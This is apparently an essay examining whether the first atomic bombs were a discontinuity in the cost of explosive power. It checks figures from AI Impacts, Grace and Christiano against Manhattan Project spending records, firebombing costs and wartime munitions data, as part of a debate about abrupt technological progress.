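| Ammonium nitrate | $1.18 a pound × 2,000 ÷ 0.42 | $5,600 |
| TNT | $5.20 a pound × 2,000 | about $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, marginal cost | $335 million ÷ 20,000 tons | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, average cost | $20 billion ÷ (9 × 20,000 tons) | $111,000 |
| Planned modern arsenal | $60 billion ÷ (3,000 × 50,000 tons) | $400 |

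The 0.42 accounts for ammonium nitrate being weaker than TNT. The $5.20 for TNT comes from a price of 44 cents a pound quoted in a congressional hearing, and the $335 million comes from a 1945 figure of $25 million. The $20 billion is the cost of the Manhattan Project, which had built nine bombs by the end of the Bikini tests in 1946. The last row is based on a plan reported in 2013, and AI Impacts offers it only as a rough comparison because some of those weapons may be refurbished old ones and at least one design is weaker than it could be.

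On these figures, building one more atomic bomb cost about 60% more than the same energy in TNT, and three times as much as the same energy in ammonium nitrate. With the factories included, the atomic bomb was more than ten times as expensive as TNT. AI Impacts therefore doubts that the first bombs made explosive power any cheaper.

Grace had reached a similar result in a 2015 post for AI Impacts, which compared a $25 million atomic bomb with $21 million worth of TNT. The post gives the bomb's yield as 200 kilotons, but its calculation only works for 20. At 44 cents a pound, 20,000 tons of TNT cost $17.6 million, and inflation between 1918 and 1945 brings that to about $21 million. For 200 kilotons, the TNT would have cost about $210 million, far more than the bomb.

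### Checking the inputs

AI Impacts' average cost is too low. It took the $20 billion from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and treated it as 2014 dollars, but Brookings was using 1996 dollars. AI Impacts also quotes $26 billion, which is in 2014 dollars and gives $144,000 a ton when divided over nine bombs. Using nine bombs also makes the cost too low, because Brookings counts spending only up to August 1945. By then the project had produced four devices, of which one was tested at Trinity, two were dropped on Japan and one was never used. Dividing by four gives about $325,000 a ton.

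The estimate of the bomb's marginal cost comes from a conversation just before the Nagasaki mission took off. Admiral Purnell asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and Sweeney answered, "About $25 million." Sweeney was not an accountant, and it is unclear from the anecdote what his figure covered.

Spending records allow a rough check on Sweeney's figure. The American programme spent $1.83 billion up to August 1945, according to Ord, and about a third of that went on running the plants rather than building them. The running costs come to about $150 million for each of the four devices, or six times Sweeney's figure. But they include the months when the plants were starting up, and they combine two very different production lines. Ord notes that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

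The plutonium bombs alone were much cheaper. By the end of 1945, the plutonium site at Hanford, in Washington State, had cost $390 million and the Los Alamos laboratory $74 million, in the prices of the time. If eight of the nine bombs built by mid-1946 used plutonium, that is $58 million each. This excludes overheads and the running costs of 1946, but most of what it includes was a one-off expense. So $25 million is a believable price for one more Nagasaki-type bomb, but not for another Hiroshima-type bomb.

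The price of TNT is less certain. AI Impacts dates it to 1920, but the hearing it cites took place in 1918. Consumer prices rose by about a third between those years, so correcting the date raises the price to about $13,800 a ton in 2014 dollars, even closer to the atomic bomb's marginal cost. But a price from 1918 is a poor guide to 1945. During the First World War, manufacturers could make toluene, the main ingredient of TNT, on a large scale only as a by-product of coke ovens. By the Second World War, according to Time's *Happy Coincidence*, making toluene had much in common with making aviation petrol. TNT had probably become cheaper, but AI Impacts found no price from that war. If TNT cost 10 cents a pound in 1945, 20,000 tons cost $4 million, about a sixth of the cost of Sweeney's bomb.

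Another flaw works in the opposite direction. AI Impacts priced conventional bombs by their filling alone, leaving out the steel case, the fuse and assembly. The United States spent $2.8 billion on bombs, mines and grenades during the war, by Ord's figures, and its air forces dropped roughly two million tons of bombs. Even if all the money had gone on those bombs, they would have cost about $1,400 a ton. About half the weight of an ordinary bomb was explosive, so a complete bomb cost at most about $2,800 per ton of explosive.

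In 1945 dollars, a ton of conventional explosive cost between $200, for TNT at 10 cents a pound, and $2,800, for the filling of a complete bomb. Sweeney's figure works out at $1,250 per ton of TNT equivalent, so one more atomic bomb may have cost half as much as the same energy in conventional explosive, or several times as much. Either way, the difference in cost was far smaller than the 2,400-fold jump in power per kilogram. With the factories and laboratories included, the first four devices cost about $23,000 a ton, at least eight times as much as conventional bombs.

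### From energy to destruction

Energy is itself a flattering measure for the atomic bomb, since the area flattened grows only with its two-thirds power. For a 21-kiloton bomb and one-ton charges, the ratio of areas is:

21,000^(2/3) ≈ 760

The bomb therefore does as much damage as about 760 well-spaced charges. The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947) gave almost the same answer. It put the energy of an atomic bomb at 20,000 tons of TNT, but said that 800 to 900 tons in smaller, efficiently dispersed charges would do the same blast damage. Those figures fit charges of about one and a half tons each.

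If one counts only the munitions, the first atomic bombs were at least about 12 times as expensive as the weapons they replaced. At the prices above, 760 tons of conventional explosive cost between $150,000 and $2.1 million, while Sweeney's bomb cost $25 million.

The Hiroshima bomb killed many people through fire and radiation as well as blast. The *Summary Report* of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of the bombing's effects, estimated that causing the same damage and casualties with ordinary weapons would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 1,200 tons of incendiary bombs, 400 tons of high explosive and 500 tons of anti-personnel fragmentation bombs. Nagasaki would have taken 125 bombers carrying 1,200 tons of bombs.

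The Survey's estimate of 2,100 tons of conventional bombs for Hiroshima is nearly three times what the blast formula gives for a 21-kiloton bomb, even though the Hiroshima bomb was smaller. The Survey had to match the deaths as well as the ruined buildings, and to allow for bombs that miss. Even so, 2,100 tons is only about a seventh of the atomic bomb's 15-kiloton yield. At $1,400 a ton, the conventional bombs would have cost about $3 million, still less than the atomic bomb when only munitions are counted.

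### One aircraft against hundreds

In a post for AI Impacts, Grace pointed out that one plane can carry an atomic bomb, while dropping many small bombs takes many planes, and that the planes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried. Grace therefore suspected that the full cost of bombing fell more abruptly than the cost of explosives.

In testimony reprinted by the bookseller Ptak (2019), Oppenheimer told the US Senate in December 1945 that he had seen an estimate that it cost the United States $10 in total to deliver a pound of explosive to the enemy. He did not know whether the estimate was reliable, but called it "surely not a crazy one". At most 70 cents of the $10 could have been the price of the bomb itself.

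At $10 a pound, the Survey's 2,100 tons come to $42 million, or about $190,000 for each of the 220 aircraft. The next table compares the $42 million with the cost of one atomic bomb and one aircraft to carry it, under four assumptions about what the bomb cost.

| Basis for the atomic bomb's cost | Cost of the bomb | Compared with 220 bombers |
|---|---|---|
| All spending to August 1945, over four devices | $458 million | 11 times dearer |
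| The same spending, over the nine bombs built by mid-1946 | $203 million | 5 times dearer |
| Sweeney's figure for one more bomb | $25 million | 1.7 times cheaper |
| Oppenheimer's forecast for large-scale production | $1 million | 35 times cheaper |

Oppenheimer made the forecast in the last row in November 1945, in a talk to the American Philosophical Society. People were dividing the project's $2 billion by the two bombs dropped on Japan and concluding that atomic weapons must be very expensive. Oppenheimer (1946) said in *Atomic Weapons* that the resulting $1 billion per bomb was too high "by something like a factor of a thousand" as a guide to the cost of any serious programme, even with no new technology. That implies a cost of about $1 million per bomb.

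The same price explains Oppenheimer's testimony to the senators that atomic bombs were more than 100 times cheaper than conventional ones for the same tonnage, and 10 to 100 times cheaper for the same area destroyed. He could not reveal what a bomb cost. At $10 a pound, delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would cost $400 million. That is over 300 times the cost of a million-dollar bomb and its aircraft, but only 16 times the cost of Sweeney's bomb and aircraft. Oppenheimer's claim therefore fits the bombs he expected the factories to turn out rather than the ones the United States had just dropped.

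His allowance for area was rather crude. He halved the bomb's energy to 10,000 tons to account for the concentration of the blast, but the War Department's later figure implies dividing it by more than 20. By that figure, the conventional raid would cost about $17 million. The million-dollar bomb would then be 14 times cheaper, near the bottom of his range, while Sweeney's would have cost more than the raid.

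Others at the time also calculated a large saving. At the end of 1945, William Shockley, later one of the inventors of the transistor, wrote a short paper on the economics of bombing. According to Ptak (2008), it concluded that the atomic bomb destroyed a square mile for a hundredth of the usual cost. General Henry Arnold, the wartime commander of the Army Air Forces, believed that atomic bombs costing $200 million could have done in a single day all the work of the B-29s over Japan, according to Time's *World War III Preview*. Allied aircraft dropped about 160,000 tons of bombs on the Japanese home islands. At $10 a pound, that would have cost $3.2 billion, about 16 times Arnold's figure. Like Oppenheimer's, his figure left out the cost of developing the bomb.

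Delivering the first two atomic bombs was also expensive. The Air Forces spent $76 million to modify 46 B-29s, train their crews and support them on Tinian, the island they flew from. Divided between the two missions flown, that is $38 million each, nearly as much as the whole conventional raid on Hiroshima would have cost. But the aircraft, like the factories, could be used again, so the cost per mission would have fallen quickly if the war had continued.

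### Christiano's comparison with firebombing

Christiano's short 2018 post, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, compared the cost per death of atomic bombs with that of firebombing cities. He cited a thesis that put firebombing at £5,000 per death, which he tentatively converted to $10,000, and assumed about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb. He concluded that the atomic bombs made during the war cost about as much per death as firebombing, even with the whole cost of the Manhattan Project included, and that by 1950 atomic bombs were ten times cheaper. He asked readers to correct him and listed his numbers being "totally wrong" among the likely errors.

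His arithmetic is correct. Killing 100,000 people by firebombing would cost $1 billion at his rate, while each of the four devices cost $458 million. His assumed death toll is also reasonable, since the two bombs killed an average of about 110,000 people each within five months. He may even have understated his case when converting from pounds. Britain held the pound at about four dollars for most of the war, so £5,000 in wartime money would have been $20,000.

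The weak point is the cost of firebombing, which varied enormously. His figure is about right for Japan as a whole. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey put deaths from all the air attacks on Japan at about 330,000, of which the atomic bombs caused 105,000 to 120,000 by the War Department's count. Dividing the $3.2 billion cost of conventional bombing by the remaining deaths gives about $15,000 per death. However, many of those raids were not meant to kill civilians. *The Firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945* (Searle, 2023) explains that most of the raids before that month used high explosive against factories and killed few people.

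The raid on Tokyo on the night of 9 March used 325 B-29s and 1,665 tons of bombs, and started a firestorm that burned 15.8 square miles of the city. *Improvised Destruction* (Ralph 2023) gives a rough estimate of 100,000 dead, while Searle gives a minimum of 83,793. At $10 per pound of bombs, the raid cost $33 million, or $330 to $400 per death. On Christiano's assumptions, the atomic bombs cost about $4,600 per death, more than ten times as much as the deadliest firebombing.

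The Tokyo raid also cost less than the atomic bombs per square mile destroyed. The War Department put the destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki at between 3.5 and 7 square miles. Using Sweeney's price and ignoring development, an atomic bomb cost between $3.6 million and $7 million per square mile, compared with about $2 million for the Tokyo raid. Oppenheimer thought the Nagasaki bomb could have destroyed ten square miles on flatter, more built-up ground, but that would still have cost $2.5 million per square mile. Tokyo was unusually easy to burn, so it shows the best that firebombing could do. In 1945, the atomic bomb was more cost-effective than the average firebombing raid but less cost-effective than the best one.

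Christiano's figure for 1950 needs the same qualification. He notes that the United States had more than 100 bombs by then. If it had 100 at $25 million each, plus an equal share of the original $1.83 billion, each bomb cost about $43 million, or $430 per death. That is 23 times cheaper than his figure for firebombing, so "an order of magnitude" was cautious. But it is no improvement on the Tokyo raid, since $43 million is close to the $42 million that the Survey's 220 bombers would have cost. The later bombs had to be cheaper to make than Sweeney's, or more powerful, to clearly beat the best conventional raids.

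### The fall in cost after 1945

Atomic bombs were becoming more powerful. Soon after the war, Time's *Progress* reported an Army general's hint that a 40,000-ton bomb was already on the way. If it cost the same as the earlier bombs, the cost per ton would have halved, but each bomb would have destroyed only about 60% more area.

Evidence on price is thinner, and much of it comes from advocates. In September 1951 Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's committee on atomic energy, argued for greatly expanding the arsenal. He said atomic firepower was "hundreds of times cheaper, dollar for dollar" than conventional explosives, in a speech quoted in *The Price of Victory in Cold War Is $5.8 Trillion*. That month he also told the Senate that within three years bombs might cost less than a heavy tank, or about $200,000, according to Time's *Cut-Rate Defense*. At 20 kilotons, a $200,000 bomb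 would cost $10 per ton of TNT equivalent, about a hundredth of the 1918 price of TNT adjusted for inflation. McMahon's "hundreds of times" is therefore plausible for bombs at the price he forecast, if they were also somewhat more powerful, but he spoke as if the saving already existed.

Four years earlier, in 1947, the War Department listed "its relative high cost as a single weapon" among the atomic bomb's limitations. The two views are compatible, because Oppenheimer was describing what large-scale production would make possible, and there was not yet much of it in 1947.

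Historians at Brookings later complained that nobody had tested the belief that nuclear weapons gave "a bigger bang for a buck". AI Impacts takes this disagreement as weak evidence that nuclear weapons were neither radically cheaper nor radically more expensive than others. The evidence is very weak, because the historians were mainly concerned with the total cost of the nuclear arsenal, which was more than $5 trillion and included missiles, bombers and submarines. A country can spend a fortune on explosive power that is cheap per ton if it buys far more than it would ever have bought in TNT.

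For the longer run, the estimate of $400 a ton for the planned modern arsenal is about 26 times lower than AI Impacts' figure for TNT. The estimate is rough, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to error. Oppenheimer's million-dollar bomb would have cost about $670 a ton in the same 2014 dollars, so the large saving required only that the factories keep running, not any later invention.

Christiano said it took about four years to make nuclear weapons and another four for them to overtake conventional explosives by a wide margin. The second figure depends on which conventional raids are used for comparison, but the order of events is well supported. Explosive power per kilogram jumped in a single step in 1945, and power per dollar improved over the following years as production grew.

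### Why there is no discontinuity to measure

One explanation for smooth progress would predict this pattern. Suppose many projects each get slightly cheaper every year, and people start each one as soon as it is worth the money. Any project that is an excellent deal this year was already a good deal last year, so somebody would have done it then. New technologies could still be suddenly very powerful, but only if they were also very expensive. The atomic bomb of 1945 seems to fit this explanation.

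Grace sets out this explanation in the 2015 post but rejects it for the bomb. Even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons impossible until shortly before they were developed, so nobody had turned them down earlier as too expensive. Once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it worth a large investment. The similar cost in 1945 therefore looks like a coincidence, and the bomb could have been much cheaper or much more expensive from the start. Grace finds more support for the idea, which Christiano shares, that progress is smooth in whatever people work hard to improve. Armies had long cared about the price of explosives, so the idea could apply here, but it doesn't explain why a weapon made in an entirely new way should at first have cost about as much as earlier explosives for the same power.

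The prices also don't show whether explosives had been getting cheaper. AI Impacts had figures for only two conventional explosives, both from the same hearing, so it did not calculate a discontinuity in cost. It defines a large discontinuity as one worth at least 100 years of earlier progress. If Christiano is right that atomic bombs were ten times cheaper by 1950, the price halved 3.3 times in about five years. That would be a large discontinuity if the price of explosive power had previously been halving no faster than once every 32 years. Explosives may well have improved more slowly than that, in which case the bomb was also a large discontinuity in cost, though a few years late. Prices from the nineteenth century to 1940 would settle the question.

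## The Manhattan Project as concentrated state spending

The first atomic bombs were expensive partly because the United States was in a hurry. By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion in the prices of the time. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks this total down by site.

| Site or purpose | Cost | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
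| Oak Ridge: gaseous diffusion | $512 million | 27% | 89% |
| Oak Ridge: electromagnetic separation | $478 million | 25% | 63% |
| Oak Ridge: everything else | $199 million | 11% | 62% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| Uranium, graphite and other materials | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% | 91% |
| Overheads and heavy water | $64 million | 3% | 60% |

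"Plant", which probably means construction and other one-off costs, took 73% of the total, slightly more than Ord's two thirds. More than half the money went to two factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. One pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter atoms cross slightly faster, and the other bent beams of uranium atoms with magnets. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for only 4%. Wellerstein concludes that the project was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of research. Oppenheimer made much the same point to Congress in 1945, saying that the bomb required scientists but that they could not have built it alone.

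The workforce grew just as quickly. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to count 125,310 contractor employees at the peak in June 1944. Less than two years earlier, the project was little more than a plan on paper. Turnover was high, with construction crews at Hanford losing a fifth of their workers in an average month, so about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

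### A small share of a very large war

These numbers are enormous for a single weapon but small compared with the whole war effort. Ord calculates that the programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending, and about a third of what the armed forces spent on clothing. It came to 0.75% of one year's national output. Grace gives the cost as "$19Bn" in the money of the time, but this is a slip for $1.9 billion, because she puts it at roughly 1% of 1943 output in the same sentence, and $19 billion would have been about 9%.

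Christiano used shares like these to argue that the bomb was a special case. In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, he said it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that was "practically outspending the whole rest of the world" on weapons, and that the bomb took a large fraction of that country's weapons budget. He then called this unfair, because the United States accounted for only about 35% of world spending on munitions, and the project for a couple of per cent of the total.

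His first correction is right for the decade as a whole but not for 1943 and 1944, when the project spent most of its money. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reprints estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, a wartime economic planner in Washington, of the combat munitions that six countries produced. The American share was 36% from 1935 to 1944, but 46% in 1943 and 45% in 1944, which is closer to the claim Christiano withdrew. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) overstates American output, citing Harrison for the statement that the United States at its peak produced considerably more than Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union combined. Goldsmith's figures put it slightly behind those three, at $38 billion against $38.5 billion in 1943 and $42 billion against $44 billion in 1944.

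The figure of a couple of per cent is about right for the busiest year, 1944, when the project spent $939 million, or 2.2% of the value of the combat munitions the United States produced. Over the whole war, the share fell to 1%. American munitions cost $183 billion between July 1940 and August 1945, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces.

The next table compares the $939 million with each main power's 1944 output, measured at American prices, to show whether another country could have paid for the project.

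| Country | Combat munitions, 1944 | The project's 1944 spending as a share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $42 billion | 2% |
| Germany | $17 billion | 6% |
| Soviet Union | $16 billion | 6% |
| Britain | $11 billion | 9% |
| Japan | $6 billion | 16% |

The cost would have been crushing for Japan, but Germany could have afforded it. Ord notes that Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States did on the Manhattan Project, so cost alone does not explain why only one country had a bomb in 1945. Governments also had to be willing to risk that much money on something nobody had shown to work.

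### Why competition usually smooths progress

Most technologies do not arrive this way. AI Impacts gives two explanations, the first of which is that costs fall steadily. Suppose a machine would be worth $100 million to its owner and would cost $110 million to build, and the cost falls by 5% a year. It costs $104.5 million after one year and $99.3 million after two, so somebody builds it then and gains less than 1%. If nobody had looked for twenty years, the first builder would have paid $39 million for something worth $100 million. Progress is therefore smoother when more people are watching and they check more often.

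The second explanation, that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about, works only if there are many small improvements to find. Seventy improvements of 1% each double a machine's performance without a noticeable jump. Progress can be more sudden when few people are searching, as in Christiano's account of the board game Go. He estimated that DeepMind's program AlphaZero was perhaps ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and he thought large gains had been available because so little money had gone into Go before. He argued that as a technology becomes important, it attracts investment and starts to develop like an industry, with fewer surprises.

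Yudkowsky doubted that competition works so well. Financial markets have far more participants than the car or chip industries and are easier to enter, yet he thought they had reacted late to Covid and to the troubles of the Chinese property firm Evergrande. This is a fair objection to the idea that investors foresee everything, but a weaker one to the two explanations, which require only that people respond fairly soon once something becomes profitable. A market that reacts some weeks late can produce a sharp fall in prices, but it doesn't leave a profitable opportunity unused for decades.

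### How the bomb escaped the usual pressures

Both explanations assume that a buyer can start small. Grace compares the bomb to toothpaste sold only by the bucket, which may be worth having even for a buyer who would have preferred a tube.

With hindsight, the United States could have skipped the uranium bomb and built only plutonium bombs. Hanford, Los Alamos, the raw materials and the other research cost $637 million, about a third of the total, and some of the raw materials went to the uranium plants. A country that knew exactly what to do might therefore have built a bomb for half a billion dollars. But no one could have known what to do in 1942. The plutonium bomb depended on implosion, and Ord thinks that if the Americans had foreseen how hard implosion would be, they might well have given up on plutonium altogether.

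The project dealt with this uncertainty by paying for several methods at once. Scientists had identified seven ways of separating uranium by 1941, and the project eventually used three (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). It also studied twelve chemical processes for extracting plutonium. By November 1942, its leaders had decided to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to full-scale production, a month before Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed that a chain reaction would work.

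This was a reasonable way to save time. Lenfle cites the economist Richard Nelson, who argued in 1959 that parallel efforts make sense when nobody knows enough to choose and there is no time to try the options one after another. With more time, Nelson wrote, it would be better to do more background research first. The Manhattan Project had the money for parallel efforts but not the time for that research. The duplication also had an unplanned benefit. Late in the war, the engineers realized that each separation method worked best at a different level of enrichment, so they linked the plants in series.

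The clearest example of how haste made the Manhattan Project less efficient is the centrifuge, which separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas. Centrifuges gave so much trouble during the war that the project dropped them, though a more patient government might have waited. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made them work afterwards with fairly minor changes, and by Ord's account they were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods.

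Secrecy only partly kept other governments from following the work. In 1939 and 1940 Szilard persuaded colleagues to hold back papers on graphite and on the idea of a plutonium bomb, and the American government later blocked such publications systematically. But Soviet physicists guessed in 1940 that an American project existed because well-known names had vanished from the journals, and from 1941 Soviet spies supplied the details. No spy could supply proof before July 1945 that the bomb would go off. Ord compares each government to a bidder in an auction where every bidder pays and only a high enough bid wins anything. A country that spent too little would lose the money and get no weapon, so each had a reason to wait until another had shown that a bomb would work.

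### Grace's explanations for the spending

Explosives made their greatest leap just when a government spent a fortune on them. This timing is odd if the leap came from physics and would have happened anyway. Grace offers several explanations and labels them all as guesses.

One explanation for the spending is that a weapon that has to be extremely powerful to exist at all may be worth a huge outlay from the start, and there is no cheaper version to buy instead. Another is the war, which made every weapon more valuable. Grace notes that these explanations partly compete. A country fighting for its survival might have paid for the most powerful version even if weaker ones had been available, in which case the lack of weaker ones explains less of the spending.

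A third possible explanation is that atomic bombs were inherently very cheap for their power, but the United States kept paying more to get them sooner, until they were no better value than ordinary explosives. This would explain why the first atomic bombs cost roughly as much as TNT per unit of explosive power, which otherwise looks like luck. Grace's evidence is that separating uranium by several methods took around half the budget, and that other countries later built bombs for much less.

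There is strong evidence that the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of the cost per bomb. According to Wellerstein, after the Trinity test Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb into several implosion bombs, but Groves refused because it would take time.

But haste doesn't explain why the price came out near that of TNT. It would do so only if somebody had compared the two prices and stopped paying for speed once they were equal. Wellerstein says that hardly anyone kept track of what a single bomb cost, and the early estimates were far too low to guide such a decision. Haste made the bombs more expensive than necessary, but the match with TNT still looks like a coincidence. Grace accepts at least one other coincidence, that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history.

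### When people knew a bomb was possible

Late recognition is the most important exception, because people cannot make small early investments in an opportunity that nobody has noticed. Grace's claim that physicists were late to think a bomb possible fits the record from 1939 to 1941 better than the claim that nobody had turned down the investment.

Physicists saw the possibility of an explosion almost as soon as they knew about fission. On 29 April 1939, less than four months after news of fission became public, the *New York Times* ran an article about large fission explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on the subject. It was still unclear whether a bomb would be small enough to carry and cheap enough to make. Ord's history shows how the estimates changed.

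| Date | Who | Uranium needed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Francis Perrin, Paris | 44 tons, or 13 with a reflector to return escaping neutrons |
| February 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, Britain | "a pound or two" |
| July 1941 | The MAUD committee, Britain | 10 kg |
| August 1945 | The Hiroshima bomb | 64 kg, of which 80% was uranium-235 |

The second estimate of the explosive's weight, made nine months after the first, was lower by a factor of at least 40,000. The drop came from Frisch and Peierls considering fairly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, where others had been thinking about slow ones, and not from any improvement in manufacturing. A slow-neutron bomb would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had split, which the American programme did not notice for two years, until the British pointed it out.

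The British government set up the MAUD committee in response to the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. The committee's report of July 1941 predicted an explosion of 3.6 kilotons, about a quarter of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, which was accurate enough for planning. Its cost estimates were far too low. It estimated $20 million for a plant making ten bombs a year, plus $1.4 million to produce each bomb. The American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much, and the running costs per bomb were about 70 times the estimate. Part of the error in running costs arose because the Americans used five or six times as much uranium per bomb, but the estimated cost per kilogram was still too low by a factor of more than ten. Governments might not have started if they had known the real cost.

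The report then sat in a file in Washington. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, did not show it to the committee's scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence in California about the results, and the two lobbied for a serious effort.

People did consider investing in a bomb and held back. In 1939 Niels Bohr objected to the cost, saying that a bomb would be impossible without turning the United States into one huge factory, and Ord says many scientists had similar doubts. The American government spent only $15 million in the three years before it committed to building one. Grace is right that there was no long period in which everyone knew how to build a bomb and waited for the price to fall, but for about three years most experts believed the price was too high. That period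 ended when a few of them redid the calculation and others managed to get it read.

Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion from the same period in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He wrote that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before running one in Chicago. The figure comes from Szilard's recollection of a conversation early that year. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it.

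Yudkowsky reports Fermi's ten per cent estimate fairly, but the circumstances weaken the example. Physicists had not yet measured how many neutrons fission releases, so Fermi was guessing at a quantity that a French team published within months. By July 1939 he was working out layouts for a reactor. Yudkowsky also recalled, without a source to hand, that a year later Fermi put useful power from fission at least fifty years away, which is hard to reconcile with the work Fermi was doing by then. The estimate shows that a leading expert can give low odds to something that is about to happen, but Fermi changed course as soon as there were measurements, so it doesn't show that experts stay wrong until the last moment.

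### Five programmes, one bomb

The five wartime programmes worked under different constraints, and Ord's account allows a rough comparison.

| Country | Commitment during the war | Main obstacles | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from 1939, enormous from September 1942 | Three years of slow committee work | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | Official from 1939, about 50 people in 1943 | German invasion, little uranium, a mistaken reactor design | 1949 |
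| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | A wrong measurement of graphite, trouble with centrifuges | 1952 |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | The same mistake about graphite, loss of scientists, no industrial stage | None |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941, about 100 researchers | Little uranium | None |

Germany had the best start. Its physicists had worked out the case for plutonium by July 1940, and in April 1942 they built a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But they had wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for slowing neutrons, so they depended on heavy water, a rare form of water that came mainly from one plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work other scientists had cited before 1933 had emigrated. Those who remained never asked for the vast expansion that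 their 1942 result might have justified, and they did not achieve a chain reaction.

Wellerstein thinks the missing industrial stage matters far more than any gap in German understanding, and he is probably right about why Germany had no bomb in 1945. But the scientific mistakes were part of the reason nobody proposed the factories. A reactor seemed to need heavy water, which was scarce, and this made the case for spending billions much weaker.

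A little information saved the Soviet programme a lot of work on reactor design. Its physicists had measured graphite correctly and published the result, but they assumed that a reactor needed an even mixture of uranium and graphite, which would work only with enriched uranium. In 1943 spies reported that the British and Americans were using natural uranium. The Soviet team then almost immediately found the right arrangement, lumps of uranium spaced through the graphite. Stalin expanded the effort again after Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work. By one estimate that Wellerstein quotes, the Soviet programme took about 600,000 people in all, or 0.35% of the population. The American project took 485,000, also 0.35% of the population. The Soviet Union, a much poorer country, therefore needed a comparable effort even though it had stolen designs and knew that a bomb was possible.

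Britain was ahead on theory in 1941, but its report and its scientists helped the Americans more than they helped any separate British bomb. None of the five countries could have hired many more first-rate physicists before the war ended, however much it spent. Ord counts scientific work as only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, but treats scientists as a separate, limited resource. The United States had gained many of the scientists Hitler had driven out.

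### What the money changed

The spending determined when the bomb arrived. The American programme achieved little in its first three years, then built both types of bomb in the next three with more than a hundred times the budget. Oliphant's flight mattered because each month that the MAUD report stayed in Briggs's files delayed the large spending.

The case that the money determined the size of the leap is much weaker. Designers had no reason to use a critical mass on a weak bomb, so a slower programme would still have gone from no bomb to a powerful one, only later. The bomb put explosive power per kilogram nearly seven thousand years ahead of its old trend, and if the first test had come in 1955 instead of 1945, that lead would have been about ten years shorter. The first bombs that the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China tested, between 1949 and 1964, are some evidence for this, since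 all had yields of about 20 kilotons or more. However, their designers knew what the Americans had achieved and had little interest in doing worse.

By paying for speed, the United States may even have hidden a sudden drop in the cost of explosive energy. A government willing to wait could have avoided paying for two giant separation plants at once, and might have had centrifuges. Its first bombs could then have been clearly cheaper than TNT for the same energy.

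Paying for the bomb early also gave the United States four years without a nuclear rival. If all the powers had waited until bombs were cheap and clearly feasible, several might have built them at about the same time.

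## What the American monopoly was worth, 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly lasted just over four years, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano suggested that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons gave its holder a decisive strategic advantage. He thought any other technology would need a much longer lead. His best guess was that two years would not have been enough, and he asked people who knew the history better to assess the idea.

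His claim can be checked against how many bombs the United States had, whether it could deliver them, and what its officers expected them to achieve.

### Japan's surrender

Historians still disagree about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to persuade the Japanese government to surrender, so the bomb's only use in war does not settle what the American monopoly was worth. Japan surrendered within a week of the bombing of Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had declared war on it the day before that bombing. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack. Paul Nitze, who worked on the Survey, saw the ruins of Hiroshima and decided that the new bomb was just a bigger bomb, according to an essay on the History News Network.

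Historians also disagree about Truman's motives. David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, thinks Truman mainly wanted to force Japan to surrender, and that the hope of gaining an advantage over Stalin was secondary. But even if the bomb did end the war, Japan was already losing badly, and the Soviet Union was a much harder test of what the bomb could make a country do.

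### How many bombs there were

The size of the stockpile was one of the best-kept secrets of the period. The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). From 1946 on, they are end-of-June counts.

| Year | Bombs in stock | Built since the previous count | Combined yield |
|---|---|---|---|
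| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 40 kilotons |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 180 kilotons |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 260 kilotons |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1,250 kilotons |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4,190 kilotons |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9,530 kilotons |

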